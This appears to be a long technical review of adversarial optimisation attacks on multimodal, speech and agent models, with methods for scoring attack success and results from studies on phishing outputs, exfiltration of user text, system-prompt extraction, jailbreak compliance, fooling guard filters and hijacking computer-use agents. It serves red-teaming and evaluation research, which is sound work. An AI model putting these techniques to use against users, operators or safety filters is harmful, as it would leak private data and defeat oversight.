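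| Reply | Exact match | Substring | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library closes at six. | Pass | Pass | 0 |
| The library closes at ten. | Fail | Fail | 3 |
| The library closes at six. I hope this helps you plan your visit! | Fail | Pass | 39 |
| I refuse to say "The library closes at six." | Fail | Pass | 18 |

The reply with the false closing time scores best of the three imperfect replies on edit distance. The refusal passes the substring rule, and similar errors occur in practice. Carlini and colleagues counted any reply containing a chosen offensive word as a success, but when they read some of the replies, they found a few in which the model wrote the word and then took it back, once by saying that it was joking.

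Bailey and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the output matched their fixed sentence exactly, since a garbled web address would be useless to an attacker and stray text might make the user suspicious. By this measure, their text attack with GCG succeeded only 13.5% of the time. However, most of the replies contained the whole sentence followed by some wrong tokens, so a substring match would have given a success rate above 50%. The average edit distance was about 12, for a sentence of 58 characters. The size of the gap between the text and image attacks therefore depends on whether the extra tokens matter.

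When the target behaviour is a template that includes the user's text, the test for success has to combine exact and looser matching. Bailey's group required the fixed parts to match exactly and the user's text to appear somewhere between them. In the harmless version, "You asked: Question: What is the capital of Japan? Thank you." would pass, but the same reply beginning "You ask:" would fail. GCG never passed this test, and its outputs were not close, with an average edit distance of about 94.

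### Scoring properties and whole answers

Comparing strings cannot show whether a reply is cheerful or answers the question. Trained classifiers can measure such properties consistently and with little compute, but they may be less accurate on text unlike their training data. For example, Zhang and colleagues used a sentiment classifier trained on about 124 million tweets, which are quite different from answers to questions about photographs.

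A language-model judge can apply almost any written criterion, but its verdicts need checking. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits judges that decide whether a reply complies with a harmful request. The researchers attacked four open models in five ways, kept the replies that one judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437, or about 22%. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance.

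The audit included only replies that one judge had already flagged, so its result doesn't mean that judges are wrong half the time in ordinary use. Selecting flagged replies removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But flagged replies are the ones counted as successes in a reported success rate, so the audit tested the cases that matter most. Adding more judges doesn't reliably fix the problem, because on several types of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

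Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how such errors distort a comparison. Let s be the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. On average,

reported rate = h·s + f·(1 − s)

In their example, two models each have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from both. The reported rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge accepts 76% of successes and 16% of failures on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second. A tester who labels a sample by hand for each model can estimate h and f, and then solve for the true rate:

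s = (reported rate − f) / (h − f)

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirm. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N, an attack that tries many slightly scrambled prompts, from first place to last. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't restore successes that the judge missed. For the first model in the example above, it would give 38% instead of 50%.

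Grading by hand is the standard for checking the other rules, but graders also need a precise criterion. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts a reply as harmful if the model tries to comply, even if its instructions would not work. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) counts only replies that are complete, on topic and realistic. A reply that attempts the task but omits an essential step would therefore count only under the first criterion. Graders should also not know which replies came from the optimised input, since they may otherwise favour the result they expect.

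| Target | Suitable rule | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Exact match, or a substring if extra text does no harm | Near misses under exact match; quoted or retracted text under a substring rule |
| Template around the user's text | Exact match for the fixed parts, substring for the user's text | Unwanted text inside the template |
| Answer with a property | A classifier for the property and a relevance check on the same reply | Errors on text unlike the classifier's training data |
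| Agreeable opening | A person, or a judge checked against people, reads the whole reply | Answers that look complete but are useless |
| Copy of a written prompt | Questions whose answers the prompt changes, graded by hand | Effects that the chosen questions don't cover |

### What to compare the rate with

The most basic comparison is with the unmodified input. When Bailey's group used an ordinary photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the model complied with 4% of harmful requests, so an attack's effect is only the increase over that rate.

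The tester should also try random noise of the same size as the optimised perturbation, because noise alone can change a model's behaviour and a researcher might otherwise credit that change to the search. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) added random noise to images and measured how often three models gave toxic replies to 1,200 prompts. The rate rose from 34.8% to 44.1% for MiniGPT-4 and from 50.5% to 57.2% for InternVL2. For LLaVA it rose only from 57.7% to 60.1%, which could be chance.

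Their noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25/255 if pixels range from 0 to 1, which makes it too strong a control for an attack limited to 8/255. A fairer control would randomly move each pixel value up or down by 8/255.

Giving the model an explicit written instruction, in the best of several wordings, shows whether it can produce the behaviour on request. This is only a benchmark, because an attacker who plants an image can't write the user's prompt.

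The natural ceiling for Prompt Matching is the score of the prompt being copied. The Eiffel Tower image scored 85%, below its prompt's 100%, but a score of 45% would be excellent if the prompt scored only 50%.

Every method in a comparison should also get the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published result on Llama 2 in which Generation Exploitation, a method that varies the sampling settings, scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. Generation Exploitation had 392 attempts at each request, while GCG had one. An attack with a 1% chance per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time:

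1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

They also sent a smaller Llama 2 model 160 unaltered requests from another study, 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 attacks in that study had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, though under a different judge. An attack that reports its best result from many attempts should therefore have to beat repeating the unaltered request.

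### Disturbing a reply and producing the target

An altered image can change a model's reply without producing the behaviour the attacker wanted. Liu and Lao (2026) measured the two effects separately in *VisInject*. They first used a list of 60 questions to optimise an image that would make sets of two, three or four open models produce a chosen phrase. The result didn't look like a real photograph, so they passed it through AnyAttack, a ready-made network that converts an image into faint noise. They then added this noise to an ordinary picture, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255.

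The researchers optimised one image for each combination of seven phrases and three sets of models, then applied each of the 21 images to the same seven pictures. They asked every model in the relevant set 15 questions about each altered picture and its original, which produced 6,615 pairs of replies.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated each pair on two four-point scales. The influence scale measured how much the reply changed, from not at all to completely. The injection scale measured how much of the target appeared: none, a related theme, a related phrase such as "account number" for "card number", or the exact or nearly exact target. A program also counted a reply as disturbed if its textual similarity to the original reply was below 0.85, where 1 means identical.

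| Measure | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed, by text similarity | about 4,390 | 66.4% |
| Substantial or complete change, by the judge | about 3,080 | 46.6% |
| Any trace of the target | 50 | 0.756% |
| A related phrase or the target itself | 19 | 0.287% |
| The target, verbatim or nearly so | 2 | 0.030% |

The 66.4% is an average of two extremes. BLIP-2 supplied a third of the pairs, and none of its replies changed, while over 99% of the other three models' replies did. Liu and Lao report in their appendix that BLIP-2 simply repeated the question for both versions of the picture, so its unchanged replies show little about resistance to the attack. They nevertheless call it immune and suggest that the narrow link between its image encoder and its language model filters out the noise. Excluding BLIP-2, 1.1% of pairs had some trace of the target.

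The similarity threshold also counts harmless rewording as disturbance. By that measure, the attack disturbed every reply from Qwen2-VL-2B, but the judge rated only 56% of them as substantially changed. Liu and Lao did not test random noise, so some of the disturbance may be what any equally strong noise would cause.

Both of the closest matches came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the target "visit www.example.com". In the case that Liu and Lao print, the picture is a screenshot of computer code, and the reply contains the address but not the word "visit", so it would fail an exact-match test. At least a trace of the target appeared about as often for the four screenshots and documents (0.77%) as for the three photographs (0.74%). Liu and Lao say that successes cluster on screenshots and documents, which may be true of the clearest cases.

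To check the judge, Liu and Lao compared 110 of its ratings with those of another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, which they called a "human labeller". On the injection scale, Cohen's kappa was 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the two models applied the instructions similarly, but they could have made the same mistakes. A person could have checked all 50 positive cases in an afternoon, and a text search could have found the verbatim ones.

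The VisInject experiment gives a good reason not to count every changed reply as a success. It is much weaker evidence about direct optimisation, because the search never worked on the altered pictures themselves. AnyAttack produced the final noise, and nothing in its training preserved a particular phrase. Liu and Lao acknowledge that this step loses part of the target, but they never scored the first-stage images separately, so they can't tell how much it loses. Unfamiliar questions can't explain the low rate, since the 15 test questions were among the 60 used in the search. When Bailey's group optimised a picture directly under the same limit of 16/255, LLaVA produced the exact sentence 99% of the time. The models and phrases differ, but the gap is too large for VisInject to be evidence that direct attacks usually fail.

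### When the loss falls but the behaviour doesn't appear

When the target is only an agreeable opening to a recipe, the chance of success is a product:

p(useful answer after the opening) = p(opening) × p(useful answer | opening)

The loss depends only on the first factor, the probability of the opening. Suppose an early version of an input produces the opening 20% of the time, and a recipe follows in 60% of those cases. A later version produces the opening 95% of the time, but a recipe follows in only 5% of those cases. The loss falls from 1.61 to 0.05, but the success rate also falls, from 12% to under 5%.

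Bailey's images had a similar problem late in training, when the model gave the opening and stopped. Zhu and colleagues studied the problem in text attacks by running GCG with 50 requests on four models and labelling 800 replies by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but in different ways. Llama 2 mostly refused, whereas Gemma 2 usually began as instructed and then gave an incomplete or unrealistic answer. Attacks that reached a lower loss led to fewer refusals but more incomplete or unrealistic answers, so the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

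To rule out a weak search as the cause, they wrote the opening directly into the model's reply and let the model continue. This is equivalent to a perfect search, yet the failure rate remained high, so the problem was the target opening itself. When they chose openings that each model tended to follow with a full answer, GCG's success on Llama 3 rose from 16% to 70%.

A poor judge can hide this failure. On Gemma 2, existing judges reported a success rate of nearly 40% when the true rate was 10%, mainly because they accepted incomplete and unrealistic answers. They never counted outright refusals as successes.

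### How much a small test can show

The Eiffel Tower image's 17 successes in 20 are reasonably consistent with any true rate from about 64% to 95%. That range is a Wilson interval, which for an observed rate p in n tests is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.85 and n = 20, the middle of the interval is 0.794 and the margin is 0.154. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give an upper limit above 100%.

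| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 16% |
| 17 of 20 | 64% to 95% |
| 170 of 200 | 79% to 89% |
| 850 of 1,000 | 83% to 87% |

Small tests are still common. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses 30 prompts per test to compare two activation targets for a piece of text meant to make Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, answer in German. At the weakest steering strength, the first target succeeded on 5 prompts and the second on 7, which is no evidence of a difference. The counts were 18 and 10 at the middle strength, a borderline result, and 20 and 9 at the strongest, a clear difference.

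These intervals assume independent tests, and asking a thousand questions about one image measures only that image's success rate. Another run of the same search might produce a better or worse image. In the template experiment by Bailey's group, the success rates for the five photographs had a standard deviation of only two percentage points, so the choice of photograph made little difference there.

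Reporting the best of several results also inflates a score. When Zhang's group tested its images on other models, it tried ten checkpoints of each image and reported the most successful. If ten checkpoints all had a true success rate of 30% and were each tested on 60 questions, with independent errors, the best would score about 39% on average.

### What a failed search means

Carlini's group tested how much a failed search proves by running searches on problems known to have a solution. They used brute force to find short texts that made GPT-2, an older language model, produce a token that normally had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. They then ran two published search methods, ARCA and GBDA, to find any text of the same length that did so. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

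The same two methods had made Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid offensive language, use such language in at most 8% of cases. This was weak evidence that Vicuna was safe, because the methods often missed solutions that were known to exist. Carlini's group conjectured that a better text search would succeed. A month later, Zou and colleagues published GCG, which elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna. The tests differed, but Vicuna was clearly much easier to attack than the earlier results suggested.

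Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a working input exists, and the search then fails to find one. By Bayes' rule, this failure lowers the chance only to 47% if the search finds existing solutions 11% of the time, but to 9% if it finds them 90% of the time. The tester should therefore measure how often the search succeeds on cases known to have a solution before drawing conclusions from a failure. Evil twins provide such cases automatically, because the original prompt is always a perfect solution.

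If a strong search fails to reproduce the behaviour with pixel changes of up to 4/255, it could still succeed with changes of up to 16/255 or with a different starting photograph.

### A checklist for a reported success rate

1. What exactly counts as a success, and does the rule require the target behaviour or only a changed reply?
2. If a classifier or language model did the scoring, did people check a sample of its verdicts for each model and each attack?
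3. Did the search, or the choice of checkpoint, use any of the test contexts?
4. How often do the unmodified input, random noise of the same size and a well-written instruction succeed? For Prompt Matching, what does the prompt itself score?
5. How many attempts did each method get, and is the figure an average or the best result?
6. How many test cases and how many separately optimised inputs does the rate rest on, and how wide is the interval?
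7. If the search found nothing, how often does it succeed on cases that are known to have a solution?

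## Unwanted behaviours reproduced in chat assistants

Optimised inputs can give a model a false belief or a persona, slant its opinions, or make it add spam to its answers. They can also produce behaviours that more directly harm an assistant's users or the companies that run it. In 2023, Bailey and colleagues tried to produce three of these more harmful behaviours in the version of LLaVA built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2: outputting a fixed message, disclosing the user's text, and complying with requests that the model should refuse. The table gives the percentage of held-out contexts in which each input succeeded. A dash marks an experiment that the researchers did not run.

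| Input | Fixed message | Disclosure | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, ε = 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Whole image, ε = 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| Whole image, ε = 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| Whole image, ε = 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| Whole image, ε = 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Whole image, ε = 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Fixed patch, 20% of the image | 100% | 92% | – |
| Fixed patch, 13% | 100% | 79% | – |
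| Fixed patch, 7% | 95% | 4% | – |
| Fixed patch, 3% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Moving patch, 80% of the image | 99% | 36% | – |
| Moving patch, 51% | 98% | 0% | – |
| Moving patch, 29% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Image without pixel limits | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Unaltered image | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Text string found by GCG | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |

### A fixed message

The required output was one sentence telling the user to download a guide from the attacker's website. The harm is the same as from any phishing message, except that this one comes from an assistant the user trusts. The test used 1,000 new instructions and counted only exact matches. When changes were allowed across the whole image, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time at every limit of 4/255 or more, and never at the two tighter limits.

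The exact-match rule probably makes this drop look more sudden than it is. If the sentence has 15 tokens and the image makes each one come out correctly 99.5% of the time, the whole sentence is correct about 93% of the time. At 80% per token, this falls to about 4%, and at 60% to about one in 2,000. Rounding may also matter at the tightest limits, because it can move a pixel by half a step and a limit of 1/255 allows only one step in each direction.

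Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, used GCG to search for text strings that produce many kinds of behaviour, mostly in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. One 256-token string made the model reply with a chosen series of digits every time, and the 70-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. Longer targets generally needed longer strings. This fits a theoretical result they cite that, under some assumptions, if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some long enough prompt will produce it.

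### Disclosure of private text

For the second behaviour, the output had to be a command that emails the user's text to the attacker. If the assistant's software carries out such commands, the attacker receives any private material in the message. Images produced the command between 73% and 96% of the time at limits of 4/255 or more. Patches produced it much less often than they produced the fixed message. A fixed patch covering 7% of the image produced the message 95% of the time but the command only 4% of the time, and a moving patch covering half the image never produced the command.

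The success rate was lower at 8/255 (73%) than at 4/255 (80%). The best possible image under the larger limit is at least as good as under the smaller one, because every image that satisfies the smaller limit also satisfies the larger. The difference must come from where each search happened to end, so little can be inferred about the limits from gaps of this size between neighbouring rows.

Geiping's group went after a different secret, the system prompt. Some companies sell assistants that are little more than a general model with a well-written system prompt, and anyone who obtains the prompt can copy the product. The target behaviour was

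B(c) = the system prompt contained in c

so each training example had its own required output. The researchers also instructed the model never to reveal its instructions. They then tested the strings on system prompts that the search had not used. With the best string they describe, replies reproduced 90% of the hidden prompt on average. Other strings for the same model recovered between 63% and 82%, depending on which characters the search could use. The figures for two larger models were 62% for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and 40% for Vicuna with 13 billion.

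One string combined the two kinds of disclosure by making the model put its system prompt inside an email command, and it scored 55%. These percentages measure how much of the target text appeared in the reply, a less strict standard than the exact match Bailey's group required.

### Compliance with requests the model should refuse

The third target was an agreeable opening to the model's reply when it received a request it normally refuses. Here the user is the attacker, and the harm comes from the content the developer meant to withhold. Bailey's group graded the replies to 100 new requests by hand and counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. The best images succeeded 92% of the time. The researchers say that images raised compliance under every limit they tested, but the evidence is weak at the two tightest limits. The model complied with 8 and 10 of the 100 requests, compared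 with 4 for an unaltered photograph, and differences that small could be due to chance.

Removing the pixel limits reduced success to 64%. An unlimited search could have found any of the more successful images, so the problem must lie in the search's objective. The likely cause is the overfitting to the opening phrase that Bailey's group noticed late in its runs. The other two columns support this explanation. For the fixed message and the disclosure, the target was the attacker's entire desired output, so fitting it more closely could only help, and the unlimited images succeeded every time. A pixel limit seems to have helped with compliance by preventing the image from fitting the opening too well.

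Geiping's group ran into a similar problem when it tried to prevent refusals by making a list of standard refusal phrases less likely. Llama 2 still refused, but in imitation Shakespearean English that contained none of the listed phrases.

### Images and text compared

The last row of the table comes from a search for 32 tokens to add to the end of each user message, with no image. Text was far worse than images at the two behaviours that required exact wording. On compliance, it did somewhat worse than the images at 8/255 and 16/255, about as well as the image at 4/255, and better than the unlimited image. Compliance is easier to produce because the model only has to open its reply agreeably, in roughly the right way. The other two behaviours also require the model to stop in the right place, which it usually failed to do when given the GCG string.

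The comparison was probably unfair to text. Bailey's group used 32 text tokens because they thought LLaVA uses that many for an image. But LLaVA's encoder divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 256 squares of 14 × 14 pixels, and the model uses one vector for each square. The image therefore seems to have had eight times as many positions as the text.

A few months later, Geiping's longer strings made a model produce fixed outputs every time and copy most of a hidden prompt into an email command, a task close to the one on which text had scored zero. The model was smaller and the scoring more generous, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the zero clearly wasn't a limit of text inputs. Text searches have since improved through better variants of GCG and better choices of target and starting point.

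It is hard to say whether images still have an advantage in newer models, because the recent studies don't repeat the comparison under equal conditions. *FORCE* (2025) compares compliance attacks on five open models. Images did better on three and text on two, but on the most recent models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL, neither succeeded more than 13% of the time. The text strings were found by a search on Mistral-7B, a text-only model, so for most of the five models the text scores depend on how well the strings transfer.

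Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, tested a different behaviour, giving wrong answers to questions that have a definite correct answer. Pixel changes of at most 4/255 lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 42% to 9% on one set of visual questions and from 73% to 11% on another. On a set of school mathematics problems, five optimised tokens in front of each question lowered the accuracy of a small Llama 3.2 model from 41% to 25%. The image changes lowered accuracy more, but the tasks and models were different and five tokens is very few. The researchers also optimised each input for a single question, which is easier than finding one input that works for many.

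The kind of model also made a large difference. Chen's group focused on latent reasoning models, which replace written reasoning steps with a few internal vectors. Five tokens reduced the accuracy of one such model, CODI, from 56% to 4% on the same mathematics problems. Altering the image reduced the accuracy of LVR, a visual model of this kind, from 72% to 0.3%. Replacing LVR's reasoning vectors with zeros left its accuracy on unaltered images at 72%, so its answer seems to have been determined before the reasoning began. A model that writes out its steps has more opportunity to correct an early mistake.

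*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) finds that small pixel changes can force a model to produce captions chosen by the attacker, including fraudulent and harassing ones, even when the model turns images into discrete tokens, as text already is. Images keep their advantage over text because the attacker still controls the pixels, which can change gradually.

Other recent work also indicates that images remain a weak point. Malik and Naseer (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, describe image input as substantially expanding the ways to attack a language model. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a joint search for an image and a text that produce a fixed reply such as "I am sorry", and leaving out either one made the attack less successful. Small changes to an image still work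 against recent open models, but none of these studies shows that images still have the large advantage over text that Bailey's group measured in 2023 for producing exact wording.

### Misdirection, endless replies and silence

Geiping's group searched for texts that produce several behaviours unrelated to a model's safety training. In one test, the required output was a web link, and the search could use only Chinese characters. In the imagined attack, a user who cannot read Chinese finds the text and asks an assistant to translate it. The text is gibberish to a Chinese reader, but the model replies with the attacker's link.

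Another test involved a customer-service assistant for a car dealer. Its system prompt stated that its answers were legally binding and that it must never promise a refund. A string of 64 tokens made it agree to a full refund every time. The same attack scored 41% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 80% on the 20-billion-parameter InternLM. When the search could use only punctuation and other non-alphabetic symbols, it scored just 10%, although such symbols had been enough to extract system prompts.

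A denial-of-service attack is meant to waste the operator's computing power. The researchers used a short greeting repeated 24 times as the target. Once the model had departed from its normal conversational style, it produced gibberish without stopping. The average reply grew from 128 tokens to 6,019. A strict limit on reply length would prevent most of this waste.

The opposite attack makes the model end its reply immediately. The target is a single token, the end-of-reply marker, and 16 optimised tokens were enough to produce it whatever text came before them. This could interrupt an automated system mid-task. Geiping and colleagues point out that operators might also use it to stop an agent they no longer control.

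Many of the successful strings look like fragments of computer code. The researchers think they lead the model to treat the conversation as a program to complete, where its usual conversational behaviour doesn't apply. Others contain an opening bracket or quotation mark that the model closes in its reply, as if finishing the user's message. Searches that excluded code symbols also succeeded, though less often, so neither feature is essential.

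The researchers' search failed to find realistic attacks made of invisible characters. It also failed to find inputs that would push the model's internal numbers beyond the range the hardware can represent. Such an overflow might have corrupted the replies to other users whose requests the server was processing at the same time.

### False alarms in safety filters

Many services use a second model, called a guard model, to reject unsafe requests before they reach the assistant. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made harmless photographs that cause guard models to raise false alarms. The photographs are designed to make the guard model output "unsafe" whatever the user asks about them. A competitor could post such photographs where a service's customers are likely to find and use them. The service would then reject legitimate requests, and its operator might eventually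 turn the guard model off.

An earlier method, MLLM-Refusal, searches for an image that makes the filter output "unsafe" for a set of sample questions, which amounts to Behaviour Matching with a constant target. Shi's group added a second term, which makes the image resemble genuinely unsafe pictures inside the filter's vision encoder. The loss is

−log p("unsafe" | x + δ, c) − λ log[ (1/m) Σⱼ exp( cos(f(x + δ), zⱼ)/τ ) ]

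where f is the encoder, the zⱼ are its outputs for m unsafe pictures, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The exponential gives most of the influence to the unsafe pictures that the image already resembles. If τ is 0.1, for example, a picture with a cosine of 0.6 has about seven times the influence of one with a cosine of 0.4. The search can therefore move towards whichever kind of unsafe picture is easiest to imitate.

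The table shows how often each method fooled Llama Guard 3 Vision, a Meta filter, with changes of up to 16/255 to one set of photographs. The realistic requests were newly written for each picture, such as requests to edit or share it.

| Method | Questions used in the search | New general questions | New realistic requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" as the output target (MLLM-Refusal) | 96.5% | 62.1% | 68.7% |
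| Matching one unsafe picture (better of two methods) | – | 60.8% | 62.2% |
| Output target and many unsafe pictures | 98.9% | 77.6% | 82.8% |

Across four filters and two sets of photographs, the combined method succeeded on 76% to 86% of realistic requests at 16/255, and on 70% to 81% at 8/255. The filters almost never flagged unaltered photographs. The researchers could also choose which label a filter gave, such as violence or sexual content, by using unsafe pictures of only one kind. Between 77% and 81% of the images received the intended label. An image made for one filter fooled another less than 4% of the time.

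Shi and colleagues argue that training on sample questions cannot work well, because nobody can list everything a user might ask. Their figures for MLLM-Refusal fit this argument, but Bailey's fixed message is a counterexample. Trained on 52,000 instructions, it worked on every held-out instruction at the loosest pixel limit. A much larger set of questions might therefore have closed some of the gap. The unsafe pictures clearly reduce the number of sample questions needed, since the combined method gained almost nothing from more than ten. It did need many pictures, however. Success on realistic requests was 38% with one unsafe picture, 82% with 50 and 85% with 100.

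### Attacks on speech recognition

Voice assistants, captions and note-taking tools depend on speech-to-text software. According to the short history in *DUAP* (2026), the first universal noises for such systems only increased errors, and later ones could force a chosen transcript. *DUAP* presents a noise that disrupts both speech recognition and speaker identification.

Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, optimised a short sound, typically about a second long, that plays before the user speaks. In one version, the target is a template:

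B(c) = s + the normal transcript of c

The attack aims to make the speech recogniser write the attacker's phrase and then transcribe the user's speech as usual. A person who skims the transcript may not notice anything wrong, and any assistant that reads it will treat the phrase as part of the user's request. Across 13 open speech recognisers, the phrase appeared at the start of the transcript 97.6% of the time on average. The rest of the transcript was nearly unchanged for most models, but for OpenAI's Whisper models, 10% to 21% of the words differed from the normal transcript.

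A second version replaces the whole transcript with a chosen sentence. It succeeded 93.4% of the time on eight recognisers, counting only exact matches. All eight generate their output one token at a time, so the sound can make them stop early. The other five transcribe each moment of the recording separately, which is presumably why the researchers didn't try this attack on them.

They also trained the sounds to work despite echoes, background noise and poor speakers, then played them through a loudspeaker 10 or 20 centimetres from a laptop. The average success rate was 91.5% for inserting a phrase and 89.5% for replacing the transcript. In a car travelling at 40 to 50 miles per hour, it fell to between 73% and 83%. In one demonstration, a user asked a voice assistant for the capital of the United States while the loudspeaker played a sound that the recogniser transcribed as "Give me a wrong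 answer". The assistant replied that the capital was Albuquerque.

The researchers shaped the sounds to resemble a phone notification or a car horn and concluded that the sounds could blend into everyday surroundings. However, listeners in their own test rated the naturalness of the attack sounds between 2.4 and 2.9 on average, on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 4.1 for ordinary sounds. The attacker also needs some control over timing. In the tests with live speakers, the sound played as someone began to speak or during a pause.

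Audio language models follow written instructions about a recording, so an attack can change the task as well as the transcript. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, placed an optimised 3.2-second clip before each recording. The simplest aim was to make the model output nothing, which could hide abusive speech from a moderation system. The clip silenced Qwen2-Audio in this way on at least 99.9% of test recordings. A 0.64-second clip failed to silence the model, although that length had been enough for a smaller Whisper model in earlier work. When IBM's Granite-Speech compared several possible outputs before choosing one, the attack's success rate fell from 98.5% to 46%, partly because the model's default settings favour longer outputs.

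The target can also be an empty transcript for one group of speakers and the normal transcript for everyone else. A clip meant to silence women silenced 92% of their recordings, but also 15% of men's. A clip meant to silence men silenced 71% of their recordings and left most of the women's transcripts intact. Another clip silenced 85% of English recordings and no Chinese ones. Such an attack would be hard to notice because the people checking the system might never belong to the affected group.

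In another experiment, the written instruction asked for a French translation, and the clip had to make Qwen2-Audio transcribe the English speech instead. The researchers took the required outputs either from human transcripts or from transcripts the model produced when asked directly. The second method is a form of Prompt Matching with hard targets. With both methods, about 96% of the output was in English, and it had only slightly more errors than an ordinary transcription.

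The two clips had different effects on a task they had not been trained for. When asked for the speaker's gender, the model normally answered correctly 93% of the time. The clip trained on the model's own transcripts reduced this only to 91%, but the one trained on human transcripts reduced it to 61%, because the model often transcribed the speech instead of answering. When the instruction also asked for the answer in French, the first clip still made the model reply in English 95% of the time. This clip seems to keep the model's output in English more than it makes the model transcribe. Both behaviours fit the training examples equally well, so nothing in the search favoured one over the other.

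Some attacks aim only to disrupt the transcript. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) added a quiet universal noise to three seconds of speech, which raised the share of wrong words from about 2% to between 10% and 19%. Noise made for each recording, using a language model that predicted the speaker's next words, raised the share to as much as 36%.

### Results by behaviour

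| Behaviour | Type of target | Model | Study and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed message | One text for every question | LLaVA with Llama 2 13B | Bailey and colleagues, 2023 | Images 94–100% at 4/255 or more; text 13.5% |
| Disclosure of the user's text | Template containing the context | LLaVA with Llama 2 13B | Bailey and colleagues, 2023 | Images 73–96% at 4/255 to 32/255; text 0% |
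| Compliance | Agreeable opening | LLaVA with Llama 2 13B | Bailey and colleagues, 2023 | Images 76–92% at 4/255 to 32/255, 64% without limits; text 82% |
| Disclosure of the system prompt | Text copied from the context | Llama 2 7B | Geiping and colleagues, 2024 | Up to 90% of the prompt recovered |
| Promise of a refund | One fixed text | Llama 2 7B | Geiping and colleagues, 2024 | 100% |
| Endless replies | A repeated greeting | Llama 2 7B | Geiping and colleagues, 2024 | Average length up from 128 to 6,019 tokens |
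| Silence | End-of-output marker | Qwen2-Audio | Ma and colleagues, 2025 | At least 99.9% |
| Transcribing instead of translating | Human transcripts or the model's own | Qwen2-Audio | Ma and colleagues, 2025 | About 96% of output in English |
| False alarms | "Unsafe", plus encoder outputs for unsafe pictures | Four safety filters | Shi and colleagues, 2026 | 70–86% on realistic requests |
| Wrong answers | A chosen wrong answer to each question | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Accuracy down from 42% to 9% on one test |
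| Phrase inserted in a transcript | Phrase followed by the normal transcript | 13 speech recognisers | Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 97.6% |
| Transcript replaced | One fixed text | Eight speech recognisers | Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 93.4% |

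## Computer-use agents and robots

When Bailey's images made LLaVA write an email command, the researchers scored only the text. A computer-use agent carries out what its model writes. It gives a vision-language model a screenshot, the user's task and a record of earlier steps, then turns the reply into clicks, keystrokes or commands. It repeats this with a new screenshot until the task is finished. Robots that run on similar models work the same way, with camera images instead of screenshots.

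Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, describe one step of such an agent with three functions, which in simplified form are

y = M(x, c), a = P(y), E′ = T(E, a)

M is the model, x is an optimised patch on the screen, and c is everything else the model receives, including the rest of the screenshot. The action parser P extracts an action a from the text y, and T describes how that action changes the computer from state E to state E′. The search can compute gradients through M but not through P or T, so it still minimises the cross-entropy of a target text. Only a live run shows whether that text has the intended effect.

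Suppose the target is a one-line command that opens the calculator. An attempt can fail at three points.

| What happens | Target text | Accepted action | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes that it might open the calculator | No | No | No |
| The model writes the command inside an explanation, where the parser doesn't look for it | Yes | No | No |
| The parser accepts the command, but a login window stops the program from opening | Yes | Yes | No |
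| The calculator opens | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Timing matters too. A command meant for a terminal does nothing useful if the agent types it before the terminal is open.

### Malicious Image Patches

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, made images that take over an agent when they appear on its screen. They tested two places where an attacker could put such an image, a desktop background and a post on the social network Bluesky. The agent ran on the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision model in Windows Agent Arena, a test environment.

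The search could change only a square in the middle of the desktop background, which made up 14% of the screenshot, or the picture in the post, which made up 12%. Each pixel value could change by at most 25/255, and by less towards the corners of the square.

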